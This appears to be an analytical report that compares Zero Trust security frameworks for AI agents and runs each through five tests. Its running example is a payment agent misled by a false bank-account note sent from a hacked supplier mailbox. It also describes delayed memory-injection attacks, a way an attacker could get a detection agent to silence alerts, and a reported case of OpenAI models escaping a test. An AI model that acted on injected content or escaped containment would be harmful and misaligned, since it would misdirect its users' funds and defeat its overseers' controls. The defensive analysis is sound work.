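Forrester, where Kindervag coined the term Zero Trust, makes Zero Trust one of six domains in its AEGIS framework (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security). The other five are governance, identity, data, application security and threat management.

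Forrester contrasts Zero Trust, which limits access, with "least agency", which limits what an agent may decide and do once it has access. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has also promoted least agency. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because least agency, like action control, fits within Zero Trust's existing terms.

The order of work is more questionable. Forrester recommends establishing governance in the first three months, modernising identity and data security by month six, and securing the agents' life cycle by the end of the first year. Least-agency limits and network segments come after that. This may be how large companies usually progress, but a company that already runs a payment agent shouldn't wait a year to restrict which accounts the agent can pay.

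Forrester's later post, *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, presents the firm's AEGIS framework as the practical companion to the six agencies' guidance on agents, and invites clients to book a session. AEGIS has 39 controls, mapped to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO 42001, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Forrester turns some of the agencies' recommendations into formal controls, such as mandatory approval before any action with irreversible effects. An assessor could test that control by asking an agent to delete a record. The controls that classify an agent's intent are harder to assess, because a log of the agent's stated reasoning may not show why it acted.

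Neither Forrester document sets rules for AI that defends a company. AEGIS includes automated responses, such as pausing an agent that requests access at odd hours, but these are controls on the agent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft *Using Zero Trust to Secure Enterprise Information in LLM Environments* addresses the narrower problem of what employees share with AI applications. The Alliance opened it for peer review until 20 December 2025. It proposes policies that limit sharing to authorised data, along with training, usage agreements and monitoring for leaks. If Ana pastes a supplier's contract into a chatbot, she is the subject, the contract is the resource and the chatbot is the destination. Ordinary Zero Trust terms work well here because the AI isn't requesting anything. They would need more adaptation for an agent that fetches the contract itself.

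### Anthropic's tiers and phases

Anthropic sells the Claude models, which many companies use to build agents. Its *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) introduced a guide with three tiers of controls, an eight-phase workflow and a part on AI-assisted security operations. The guide therefore has a better claim than the Microsoft or Forrester frameworks to cover both Zero Trust for AI and AI for Zero Trust.

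Anthropic, which sells language models, describes them in its guide as "inherently somewhat insecure", according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The controls selected below come from Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), which lists them by tier. Pomerium sells access-control software and offers at the end to help readers reach the top tier.

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
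| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates, which both sides of a connection check | Keys in secure hardware, with attestation |
| Permissions | By role, with everything else denied | By attributes such as time and data sensitivity | Checked at every action, and expiring when the work is done |
| Isolation | Services accept only the callers they name | A separate sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data while programs use it |
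| Response | Alerts at fixed thresholds, then triage | Learned baselines and automatic containment | Machine learning and automated response plans |
| Text in and out | Format checks and pattern filters | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Trained classifiers and human approval |

The payment agent doesn't fit neatly into one tier. Its permissions are close to the Advanced tier because it uses short-lived tokens and attribute-based rules, and the decision point checks every call. Its identity might meet only the Enterprise tier. A company can handle this by rating each control separately, but an assessor would learn little from "our agents are at the Enterprise tier" without those ratings.

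Anthropic calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized on its web page, but Pomerium and others summarizing the guide call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" can mean either the middle or the top tier. Anthropic also expects the current higher tiers to become the minimum in the future, so a claim to have reached a tier would also need a date.

The workflow is easier to follow. Black & White Path, in *Anthropic’s “Zero Trust for AI Agents” Ebook*, lists eight phases:

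1. Agree on security, legal and business requirements.
2. Manage supply-chain risk, with an inventory of models, data and other components.
3. Define what the agent may do and when it must refer a decision to someone.
4. Defend against prompt injection by isolating untrusted input.
5. Restrict the tools and check the values passed to them.
6. Protect the agent's credentials.
7. Protect its memory.
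8. Measure how long problems go unnoticed, what share of alerts somebody investigates, and whether the agent's behaviour is consistent and explainable.

The phases cover nearly every weakness in the payment agent, but their controls wouldn't fix all of them. For phase 7, SuanNi reports in *Zero Trust for AI Agents* that companies should separate memory by session and user, set expiry dates and verify the contents with hashes. Separating sessions would keep Monday's false account number out of Tuesday's payment, but Ana couldn't ask the agent to pay the invoice they had discussed. Hashes wouldn't help, because the number was already false when the agent saved it.

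#### Impossible or just tedious

Anthropic tests every control by asking whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Hardware-bound keys, expiring tokens and network connections that don't exist pass this test. Text-message login codes, unusual port numbers and rate limits fail because an AI attacker can keep trying with little effort.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, rates this question as the guide's most useful idea but points out that attackers have to pay for the models they use. That cost may not deter many of them. If each attempt costs ten cents, an attacker can make 100 attempts for only $10, which would probably be enough to get past a filter that blocks 99% of them.

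The same arithmetic counts against some of Anthropic's own recommendations. The tiers include pattern filters and classifiers, which make prompt injection harder but not impossible. They should therefore fail this test, as should most defences that rely on recognising hostile text. Removing them for that reason would be a mistake, because the test is better suited to choosing a company's main control than to deciding which controls to have.

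Rate limits are also difficult to classify. Resilient Cyber's account of the guide lists them among "hard boundaries", the controls that hold whatever a model has been manipulated into doing. They can be either hard boundaries or mere delays, depending on what they limit. A limit on login attempts only delays a patient attacker, but a limit of 20 account suspensions an hour caps the damage a misled security agent can do before anyone notices.

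*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* finds the security content competent but objects that the guide names no authors and cites no sources. It also finds mistakes in the guide's history. The guide traces Zero Trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST in 2020, omitting the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The guide also states that all US federal agencies must adopt Zero Trust by 2027, although the civilian agencies and the defence department have separate targets and dates. These errors don't affect the controls, but they give readers some reason to check the guide's unsourced claims.

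The workflow also includes tips on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the review describes these tips as a feature list that doesn't explain how to deploy anything. On the podcast Practical AI, Daniel Whitenack, whose own company sells software for governing agents, says Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it would like companies to build their agents on its technology. Still, most of the controls in the tiers would work with any supplier's model.

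### AI in Anthropic's security operations

The last part of the guide covers "Agentic SOAR". Ordinary SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs response plans that people wrote in advance. In the agentic version, according to Black & White Path, AI agents can respond to new situations without such a plan. An agent with read-only access to the logs first investigates each alert and gathers evidence, and analysts handle the alerts that need judgement.

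Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) had given much of this advice a month earlier. It recommends that companies authenticate and authorise every request between services, and have a model review alerts before people do. It also recommends that models take notes, collect evidence and draft reports during an incident, while people decide on containment and on what to tell customers.

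This is a sensible division of work, and the read-only limit is easy to check, but it's less clear how the division fits the tiers. The Enterprise tier includes automatic containment, such as ending sessions and revoking credentials, yet the guide also tells companies to automate the bookkeeping and not the decisions. The two are compatible if approval in advance counts as a human decision, as it seems to in the Australian advice. In the April article, Anthropic advises deciding beforehand who can authorise emergency actions, but that doesn't settle whether a model may trigger one.

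Anthropic also recommends giving models more power, because it thinks they can now run the whole cycle of detection work, including reading threat intelligence, writing detection rules, searching for matches and tuning which alerts fire. But a model that can tune alerts can also silence them. If an attacker planted a false report that a certain kind of data export was harmless, the model might stop flagging those exports, and the read-only triage agent would never see the alert. Permission to change detection rules should therefore have limits at least as strict as those on permission to suspend an account.

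Anthropic's advice on how to begin is practical but needs a better measure of success. Anthropic suggests that a company choose one detection rule with many false alarms, have a model investigate each alert, and compare the model's answers with a human reviewer's for two weeks. If they agree often enough, the company extends the trial to the next rule. But suppose the rule fires 1,000 times in those two weeks and ten of the alerts are real attacks. A model that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and miss all ten attacks. Missed attacks are the better measure, as in Canale's tests, and the company may need to stage attacks to have enough to count.

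The most relevant advice for test 3, as reported by Black & White Path, is that companies should treat Agentic SOAR, the security system itself, as a high-value target, run it in a hardened environment and verify its integrity. Together with read-only access and human decisions on containment, this comes close to a rule for AI that enforces policy. To pass fully, the guide would also need to state which automatic actions are allowed and who may change detection rules, and to apply the tiers for business agents explicitly to security agents.

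OpenAI has also published a guide to securing agents in companies. It treats Zero Trust as one of several established foundations, alongside identity management and secure software development, and describes an effort to extend existing frameworks to agents. The guide is closer to an introduction to these methods than to a competing framework.

### Three research proposals

*Zero Trust for AI Systems* has controls that are easier to check than those in the other research papers. It divides an AI system into four layers: the training data, the supply chain that provides the model, the pipeline that builds and updates it, and the running model that answers requests. It gives each layer its own enforcement points and lists the evidence an organisation should keep for an auditor for each control. The last column below is not from the paper.

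| Threat | Controls | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Verify sources and hash the data on arrival | Records of origin, hash logs | Whether a genuine source sent false records |
| Model tampering | Sign the model and monitor its integrity while it runs | Signatures, runtime logs | Whether the model was sound when somebody signed it |
| Prompt injection | Validate input, filter output, authorise tool calls | Validation logs, injection alerts, authorisation logs | Whether the filter missed an attack |

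An assessor would know which documents to ask for, which most of the official guidance doesn't specify. The evidence shows that an organisation applied a control, but not whether it worked. The theft from Northfield Paper's customer could happen even if all three kinds of record for prompt injection were complete.

The paper also has a maturity scale from L0 to L3, based on features such as a model's provenance and attestation while it runs. It maps its controls to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the US defence department's Zero Trust guidance and ISO 42001. According to the paper, these mappings are meant to help an organisation prepare for an assessment but don't certify compliance.

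The paper's terms are a problem for test 2. It treats data, models, pipelines and running services as "trust subjects", each with an identity to verify. In SP 800-207, a training archive would be a resource, since it doesn't ask for access. The paper's approach usefully makes an organisation check the archive as well as the people who open it. But a rule that limits what "subjects" may do would then also apply to stored data, such as a folder of invoices. Calling the archive a resource with a verified origin would achieve the same thing without changing what "subject" means in SP 800-207.

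A scenario illustrates how the architecture would reduce threats in a defence setting. It can show that the parts fit together, but not how often attacks would succeed or how much work it would take to collect the evidence.

Huang and colleagues address delayed attacks on an agent's memory. They use the name Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection for an attack that stores a hidden command in an agent's memory and triggers it later, perhaps in another session. Their architecture joins four things:

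- identities that agents can prove cryptographically without relying on a central authority
- a naming service through which agents find one another
- runtime environments that adapt to how far the system trusts an agent
- monitoring of behaviour, with an audit of the chain of causes behind an action

"Unified" here means these parts work as one system for agents. The monitoring could use AI, but the framework doesn't cover judging requests from people.

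Huang and colleagues also define the attack mathematically, using four functions (φ, τ, σ, δ) for how the attacker alters the memory, when the hidden command triggers, how well it avoids detection and how much damage it does. The notation is a little careless, since the same symbol stands for the detection methods in the third function and the damage in the fourth.

Their model of memory is more useful. Each entry records its content, time, source and a trust score, which would help with Monday's false account number much as Girrens and Wang's tags do. Someone still has to decide how to set the score, and if an email from Northfield's real address received a high one, the theft would go through.

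The paper claims "provable security guarantees" with a bounded probability that an attack succeeds. Every probability is at most 1, so the claim means little without a figure for the bound, and the abstract gives none. Even a low bound would depend on how often each defence fails and whether the defences fail together. Those have to be estimated from attacks on a working system, because a proof can't supply them.

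The authors also have their own frameworks to promote. One author, Hammad Atta, works for Qorvex Consulting, and the paper cites the Qorvex Security AI Framework as a model of the problem.

*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys security for systems in which several language models work together on devices such as cars, often with help from larger models in the cloud. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that many published defences fit Zero Trust principles, but that a comprehensive framework for such systems "remains absent". To fill the gap, they offer a "unified vision" that combines defences for individual models, such as identification and context-aware access control, with defences for the whole system, such as proactive maintenance and blockchain-based records.

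The survey organises other people's work and proposes a design, so it has no test results of its own. Two of its proposals would be hard to apply. Liu and colleagues want formal verification of every user input and every model output. Formal verification means proving mathematically that something meets a precise specification, and nobody has such a specification for an ordinary email or a summary of one. Formal verification could work for a structured tool call with a fixed list of permitted values.

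They also extend least privilege to the choice of model, so that each request goes to the least capable model that can handle it. This saves computing power and limits what a hijacked model can do, but a weaker model may also be easier to hijack. For the payment agent, a small model might be fine for extracting an invoice total, if it has no tools and ordinary software checks its answer. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether a note about new bank details looks suspicious.

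All three papers are about protecting AI. Research on using AI for Zero Trust mostly appears separately, such as Agentic-ZTA, which uses language models to make access decisions.

### Test results

"Open" means the published description doesn't settle the question. The results for Anthropic combine its May guide with its April advice on security operations.

| Framework | Date and status | 1. Both directions | 2. One vocabulary | 3. Rules for AI in access decisions | 4. Data, models, content and actions | 5. Checkable |
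| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Zero Trust for AI | March 2026, released, with AI tests to follow | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic, Zero Trust for AI agents | May 2026, released | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Zero Trust for language-model environments | Late 2025, peer-review draft | No | Open | No | Partly | Open |
| Forrester, AEGIS | Released | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
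| *Zero Trust for AI Systems* | February 2026, research proposal | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | August 2025, research proposal | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2025, survey | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Anthropic's guidance narrowly passes test 1. It covers the design of both the agents that a company protects and the agents that help protect it. Its advice on AI for defence is mostly about alerts and incidents, with little on how a model should judge an ordinary access request, but ending a session or revoking a credential is also an access decision. NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers more uses of AI in defence but connects them less closely to Zero Trust.

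## The gaps that remain and why they are hard to close

None of the frameworks in the previous two sections passes all five tests, and most of the failures come from five gaps. The examples below use the company with the payment agent and its supplier, Northfield Paper.

| Gap | What it means for the company |
| --- | --- |
| No agreed rule on how a decision point should use an agent's earlier actions | The agent changes Northfield's bank account and then pays into it, and both requests pass |
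| No accepted scale for how well an organisation secures its agents | The company could reach the top level of CISA's maturity model although nobody has rated the agent |
| No common way to check the authority of another organisation's agent | Northfield's own billing agent asks for the change of account, and the company can't tell who at Northfield authorised it |
| No shared terms across the documents on Zero Trust, AI and identity | A rule for "agents" may cover the payment agent, a program on Ana's laptop, or both |
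| No complete rules for AI that takes part in access decisions | The company has detailed advice on limiting its payment agent, but only partial advice on what its security agent may do alone |

Each gap has a plausible explanation. Access policy may be unsuited to agents because it evaluates one request at a time. An agent's security may be impossible to measure. Agents deal with other organisations, which a company's policy doesn't bind. The bodies that write the documents are divided and slow, and many agencies haven't finished their basic Zero Trust work. Or governments may have decided against a separate framework for AI.

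### Policies that judge one request

The missing rule on earlier actions might follow from how access control works:

1. A policy decision point approves or refuses one request at a time.
2. Several requests can do harm together even though each is acceptable alone.
3. A decision point that looks only at the current request will approve all of them.
4. Agents take far more steps than people and combine them in ways that nobody planned, so they will do this kind of harm more often.

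The theft through Northfield's mailbox worked this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may chain tools or actions in unexpected sequences, which can turn minor errors into major problems.

But a decision point can take the past into account. SP 800-207 already prefers trust algorithms that use a subject's recent activity, and the payment agent's $20,000 limit works only because something adds up the earlier payments. In general, the decision point can keep a record *s* of what has happened, decide each request *r* using both *r* and *s*, and update *s* after every action.

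The record can be small. An agent with 30 kinds of action has 900 possible sequences of two actions and 27,000 of three, so nobody could write a rule for each. But if the company records when each supplier's bank account last changed, it can refuse payments to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier. That one rule covers every sequence in which the change comes before the payment, however many steps come between. A company with 1,000 suppliers, each of which changes accounts every five years, would make about 200 calls a year.

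But somebody has to decide before the harm occurs what to record. A record of bank changes wouldn't stop an agent from reading staff salaries and later mentioning them in a letter to a supplier. A broader rule could forbid agents to send anything out after reading confidential data, but then a payroll agent couldn't send payslips. CaMeL tracks the history of every value more precisely than such a rule would, but it still roughly halved the number of tasks that agents completed.

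The record also has to be in one place. If the supplier register and the payment system have separate decision points, the payment system may have no record that the account changed. An agent could spend $40,000 under a $20,000 limit if two gateways each kept their own total. The central decision point that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend would solve this, although every service would then depend on it.

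NIST lists unusual sequences of actions among the topics for its next Cyber AI Profile, but only as something to monitor for. Monitoring might not catch the theft until the money is gone. The same list includes transaction limits and extra approval for sensitive operations, and NIST could easily add rules against known dangerous sequences.

This explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Sequences of actions that nobody foresaw are hard for access control to handle, but familiar ones, such as changing an account and then paying it, need only a rule that somebody could write today.

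### Measuring how secure an agent is

CISA's maturity model rates an organisation on five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Each pillar has four levels: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. In kmithilesh's summary, the identity pillar starts with static passwords and permanent access and ends with continuous checks and access tailored to each action. An assessor can observe most of this.

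Such maturity levels are harder to write for agents. A level is useful only if an assessor can tell whether an organisation has reached it, and if organisations at higher levels are more secure. For agents, the second condition seems to require knowing how they will behave. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the weaknesses of current evaluations make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". If they are right, nobody can reliably show that an agent at the Optimal level is safer than one at the Initial level.

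One difficulty is that it takes many tests to show that an agent is reliable enough. In a comment sent to NIST in March, Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% (summarised in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam, 2026). If an agent passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The agent would therefore have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure to demonstrate 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to demonstrate 99.999%.

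A power company could afford the tests. At the 10 to 24 cents that a run of Trident cost, 300,000 runs would cost $30,000 to $72,000, though the company might have to repeat them whenever the model changed. The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of real work, while an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the tests missed. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is developing tests of agent hijacking with realistic environments and automated attacks. These should give better estimates, but attackers could still look for inputs that the new tests don't cover.

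A maturity model could avoid most of this by rating containment, meaning how much an agent can do if it goes wrong. An assessor doesn't need to predict the payment agent's behaviour to check any of the following:

- whether the payment system refuses a $6,000 payment that the agent requests
- whether the agent can reach a service that isn't on its list
- how long the agent can keep acting after somebody revokes its identity
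- whether staff confirm that a fix worked before they turn the agent back on

The company can state some results in dollars. With the $20,000 limit on each task, a fully hijacked payment agent can misdirect at most $20,000 in a morning. With only the $5,000 limit on each invoice, it could misdirect $1 million across 200 invoices. Interest in this approach is growing, and *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* (Mehta, 2026) calls runtime containment the emerging standard for Zero Trust.

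kmithilesh has already drafted levels for AI, with a scorecard that rates eight areas from 0 to 3. Some of the levels are easy to observe. At the top level for visibility, for example, new AI systems must show up in the organisation's inventory within 24 hours, so an assessor could install an unregistered test agent and wait a day. Others, such as "continuous" risk scoring, would show only that the organisation runs a scoring tool. CISA's existing levels have the same weakness, and organisations find them useful anyway.

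Containment has limits too. A company can cap the money an agent spends, but it's much harder to cap the harm from a leaked patient record. Containment can also fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's models escaped from a test through a flaw nobody knew about.

Because validation is difficult, there is good reason not to certify that an agent will behave well, but CISA could still add levels for agents to its model by basing them on containment.

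### Agents from other organisations

Suppose Northfield starts using its own agent to send invoices and update its details with customers. The payment agent's company can write rules for its own agents, but it can't tell Northfield how to run the billing agent. When the billing agent asks to change Northfield's bank account details, the company doesn't know who at Northfield authorised the change, what limits Northfield set, or what the agent had just read. The company would have these facts about its own agents, but here its policy decision point has to decide without them. If many agents work across companies, many access decisions will have this problem.

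Federated identity already solves part of the problem. When an employee of one company opens a project site at another, the site sends her to her own employer's login page. Her employer checks her identity and returns a signed statement, and the site then decides what she may see, so neither company needs the other's passwords. CISA's model includes this kind of cooperation in its Optimal level for identity, where organisations have fully integrated their identity stores with those of their partners.

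Northfield could sign a similar statement for its billing agent, including the name of the employee who authorised the change and the limits on the agent's authority. The company would check the signature and then apply its own rules, including the phone call. It wouldn't have to rely on Northfield's policy, which is the kind of trust Zero Trust is meant to avoid.

A few things still don't cross the boundary well:

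- **Meaning.** Northfield's statement may give the agent permission to "manage accounts", which the company could interpret as its contact details, its bank details or both.
- **Revocation.** If Northfield suspends the agent, the company may still accept its token until the token expires.
- **Scale.** If 100 companies settled these questions in pairs, they would need 4,950 agreements. With a common format, each company would have to adopt it only once.

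A common format is therefore important, and several organisations have proposed one. According to Wallsten and Lam, GoDaddy wants to tie agents' names to internet domains, Cloudflare wants cryptographic proof of permissions, and the OpenID Foundation favours signed metadata. NIST is at an earlier stage. Its list of topics for the profile includes identifying where interactions between tenants (separate customers of a shared cloud service) could create risk.

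Delegation is hard to standardise because it can cross the boundary between organisations, but that boundary isn't a fundamental obstacle to Zero Trust. This explanation also has the weakest evidence. Most of it consists of proposals and arguments about what agents will need, with no measurements of how often agents work across organisations or how often the checks between them fail.

Even a perfect signature wouldn't have helped when the thief broke into Northfield's mailbox, because the company would have received a genuine credential from a deceived or hacked supplier. The phone call works in that case because the thief doesn't control Northfield's phone.

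### Divided institutions and unfinished work

The lack of shared terms may have a more ordinary cause. Reconciling them would require somebody with authority over all of the documents, enough time to agree on definitions before the technology changed again, and organisations ready to apply the result, and each of these is doubtful.

Responsibility for the relevant frameworks, requirements and standards is spread across several organizations. NIST publishes the Zero Trust architecture and the AI Risk Management Framework, CISA publishes the maturity model, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets requirements for federal agencies. The IETF maintains OAuth. The OpenID Foundation has maintained identity standards for nearly two decades, according to its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

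But divided ownership is less of an obstacle than this list suggests, because NIST publishes so many of the documents itself. Its teams are responsible for the Zero Trust architecture, the AI framework, the Cybersecurity Framework, the SP 800-53 controls and the SP 800-63 digital identity guidelines, so ownership of these is divided only within one agency. At the May working session, NIST presented four related projects together: the Cyber AI Profile, the control overlays, the agent identity project and the agent research at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The teams evidently talk to one another, so a common glossary should be possible.

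The technology moves faster than the documents. SP 800-207 dates from 2020. NIST published a new edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning in March 2025 and had issued another draft, focused on agents, by November 2026. The agent identity project was still setting out its basic ideas in the second half of 2026. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for designing one.

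Yet slow revision can't fully explain the inconsistent terms. SP 800-207 is the oldest of these documents and the only one in the official group that passes test 2. Its terms have lasted because they are general enough to apply to software developed after it was published. A short set of definitions could last just as well, even if the advice built on it needed updating every year.

#### The GAO review

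The evidence for unfinished work comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 18 November, compared the Zero Trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. As of August, 17 of the agencies had not addressed all of it.

FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that twenty of the agencies had fully developed plans. NASA's plan met the requirements only in part, and the Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it tracks progress separately in its many component agencies. OMB also asks agencies to document the maturity level of their most important systems. Thirteen had done so fully, six partly and three not at all.

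The results for identifying actors are the most relevant to AI. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to fully identify the actors on their systems, a step in NIST's guidance on moving to Zero Trust. SP 800-207 counts software as a possible subject, so a complete list of actors would include AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing every unregistered agent, but a department that did this without a complete list would probably also cut off programs it needs.

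Even the departments whose agencies wrote the guidance have not finished their own Zero Trust work. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, received four recommendations, including one to document who is responsible for that work. GAO told the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to finish documenting its maturity levels on CISA's own model.

GAO made 40 recommendations to 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with theirs, and four neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials gave many reasons for the shortfalls, including limited staff and money, so better coordination between the bodies that write the documents wouldn't fix every shortfall.

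GAO's review is limited evidence about security because it assessed plans. The five successful agencies may still have much to build, and some of the other 17 may have good controls that their plans don't describe. The review is also better evidence about whether agencies could apply a unified framework than about why nobody has written one. An agency that hasn't listed its own software would struggle to apply such a framework, but NIST could still publish it.

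Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence, a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders. Nearly all agreed that organisations should govern AI like any other identity under Zero Trust, but only 11% said they had fully integrated AI into their Zero Trust architecture. Only 13% enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services. The page promotes a downloadable report, and respondents probably differed on what "fully integrated" means, but the gap between nearly all and 11% is too large for differing definitions to explain much of it.

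#### What respondents told NIST

In January, NIST published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 500 responses, of which Wallsten and Lam count over 80 as substantive. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

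| Subject | Common position | Disagreement or complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new framework | NIST should add to its existing frameworks | A minority wants to treat agents' behaviour as a separate field |
| How new agents are | They act with delegated authority, keep memory and take many steps at high speed | Some call them a different category of system, others a further development of AI |
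| Prompt injection | The model can't be the only defence, so fixed rules outside it must also apply | Some want stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine for each agent |
| Identity | Each agent needs its own credentials, and SP 800-63 is an incomplete starting point | Several companies promote their own designs |
| How strict to be | Trade associations want voluntary guidance based on risk | Guidance that suits the largest companies could shut out small developers |

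Most respondents want fixed rules enforced outside the model. This is encouraging for a unified framework, because Zero Trust already describes such a layer, the policy enforcement point. Anthropic and Microsoft also both told NIST that the government's definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where nobody breaks in but an authorised agent causes harm. Under those definitions, a company might not be sure whether a wrong payment by its own agent counts as an incident.

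The common positions deserve some caution. Wallsten and Lam give examples of each position but don't count how many filings express it. Many respondents sell agents, cloud services or security products and already comply with NIST's frameworks, so they would naturally prefer adding to those frameworks over starting again.

Wallsten and Lam use agent identity as their clearest example of how a standard could affect competition. The design NIST chooses will become the default that every other company builds for, giving the company behind it a lasting advantage. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but courts may use it to judge negligence, government buyers may require it, and insurers may ask for it. NIST therefore has good reason to take its time over identity, since a bad choice would be hard to reverse. It doesn't have the same reason to delay a shared glossary, which wouldn't favour anybody's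 product.

### Existing frameworks or a separate AI pillar

Governments may also not be interested enough in a combined framework to write one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. NIST prefers to add advice on agents and on Zero Trust to selected rows of its profile, and most respondents want additions too. Each addition goes into the document that already covers its subject. AI that evaluates access requests falls partly under Zero Trust and partly under AI security, so each group of writers can reasonably leave it to the other. This could explain why no document has complete rules for it.

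The best argument for using existing frameworks is that a single attack can involve both AI and other systems. The theft through Northfield's mailbox involved a hacked email account, a false note that an AI model treated as true, a permission to edit the supplier register, and a payment. A team responsible only for AI would have seen one of the four. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect the distinction between AI risks and other risks to keep fading as organisations build AI into more of their work. A separate framework would also compete for staff and money, which the agencies in GAO's review already lack.

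kmithilesh, the Netskope employee who proposes a sixth pillar for CISA's model, starts from a different problem. When an agent works, it logs in with an account (identity), runs on a server (devices), calls outside services (networks), uses tools (applications) and reads files (data). Five teams can each do their part correctly while nobody decides whether the agent should be sending emails on behalf of a vice president. Nobody clearly owns the model either, including its versions, its training records and the safety tests it must pass before use. If all five teams patch their own part, each may assume that another team has dealt with the rest. Regulators also want one coherent set of evidence about each AI system, which five teams would find hard to assemble.

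Under this proposal, the AI pillar would include a registry of agents, limits on what each may do, and rules for when a person must approve an action. The other five pillars' existing tools would enforce those limits and rules.

Some respondents to NIST's request would separate the fields further. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argues that an agent can be technically secure and still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour, so NIST should recognise behavioural safety as a distinct domain of security. By contrast, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition calls agentic AI an evolution of AI.

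The two main positions are close. kmithilesh would keep the existing controls, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would assign clear responsibility for AI risks. They still disagree, mostly about whether AI needs its own place in the organisation chart and its own score.

The proposal for a sixth pillar also shows how hard it is to draw the boundary. kmithilesh assigns control of the documents that AI systems retrieve to the data pillar, but lists much the same control under the AI pillar. A company that followed both lists could end up with two owners for one control, which is nearly as bad as having no owner. The proposal also calls a whole pillar an "enforcement point", a term SP 800-207 uses for a single component. Its roadmap starts with finding unapproved AI applications and controlling what employees upload to them, and Netskope sells products for both.

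On balance, the case for existing frameworks is stronger, but kmithilesh is right that somebody has to be responsible for deciding what agents may do. An organisation can name that person without adding a new pillar, and kmithilesh recommends naming them before deploying any controls. A separate score for AI would still make neglect easier to see.

Either approach could include rules for AI that takes part in access decisions. Under existing frameworks, NIST could add them to the profile's advice on defensive AI. Under kmithilesh's proposal, AI risk scores feed into the policy engine at the Optimal level and can change who gets access, so the AI pillar would need rules for the system that produces those scores. So the choice to use existing frameworks explains why no separate combined document exists, but not why the rules are missing.

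### Which explanations have the most evidence

The explanations below are ordered by the strength of the evidence that each is true and accounts for its gap. Ordering them by difficulty would give a different list, because measuring how agents behave is probably the hardest of these problems and agreeing on terms is one of the easiest.

1. **Institutions.** GAO's audit of 22 agencies is independent and specific, and the dates of the documents show how slowly they change. The evidence is best for the unfinished work in agencies and weakest for divided ownership, since NIST publishes so many of the documents. The audit also explains slow adoption better than it explains the lack of shared terms.
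2. **Choice.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, NIST, and most of the respondents that Wallsten and Lam describe have all stated their preference for existing frameworks. That this preference left AI in access decisions without complete rules is a reasonable inference, but nobody has shown it.
3. **Measurement.** Six government agencies consider reliable validation of agents nearly impossible, and the number of tests required for high reliability supports them. The explanation ranks lower because a maturity model could rate containment instead.
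4. **Single requests.** Scenarios and small experiments show that harmless-looking steps can add up to harm. But access policies can use history, so this explains only the sequences that nobody foresaw.
5. **Other organisations.** The evidence consists mostly of proposals for new identity standards, and federated identity already does much of the work.
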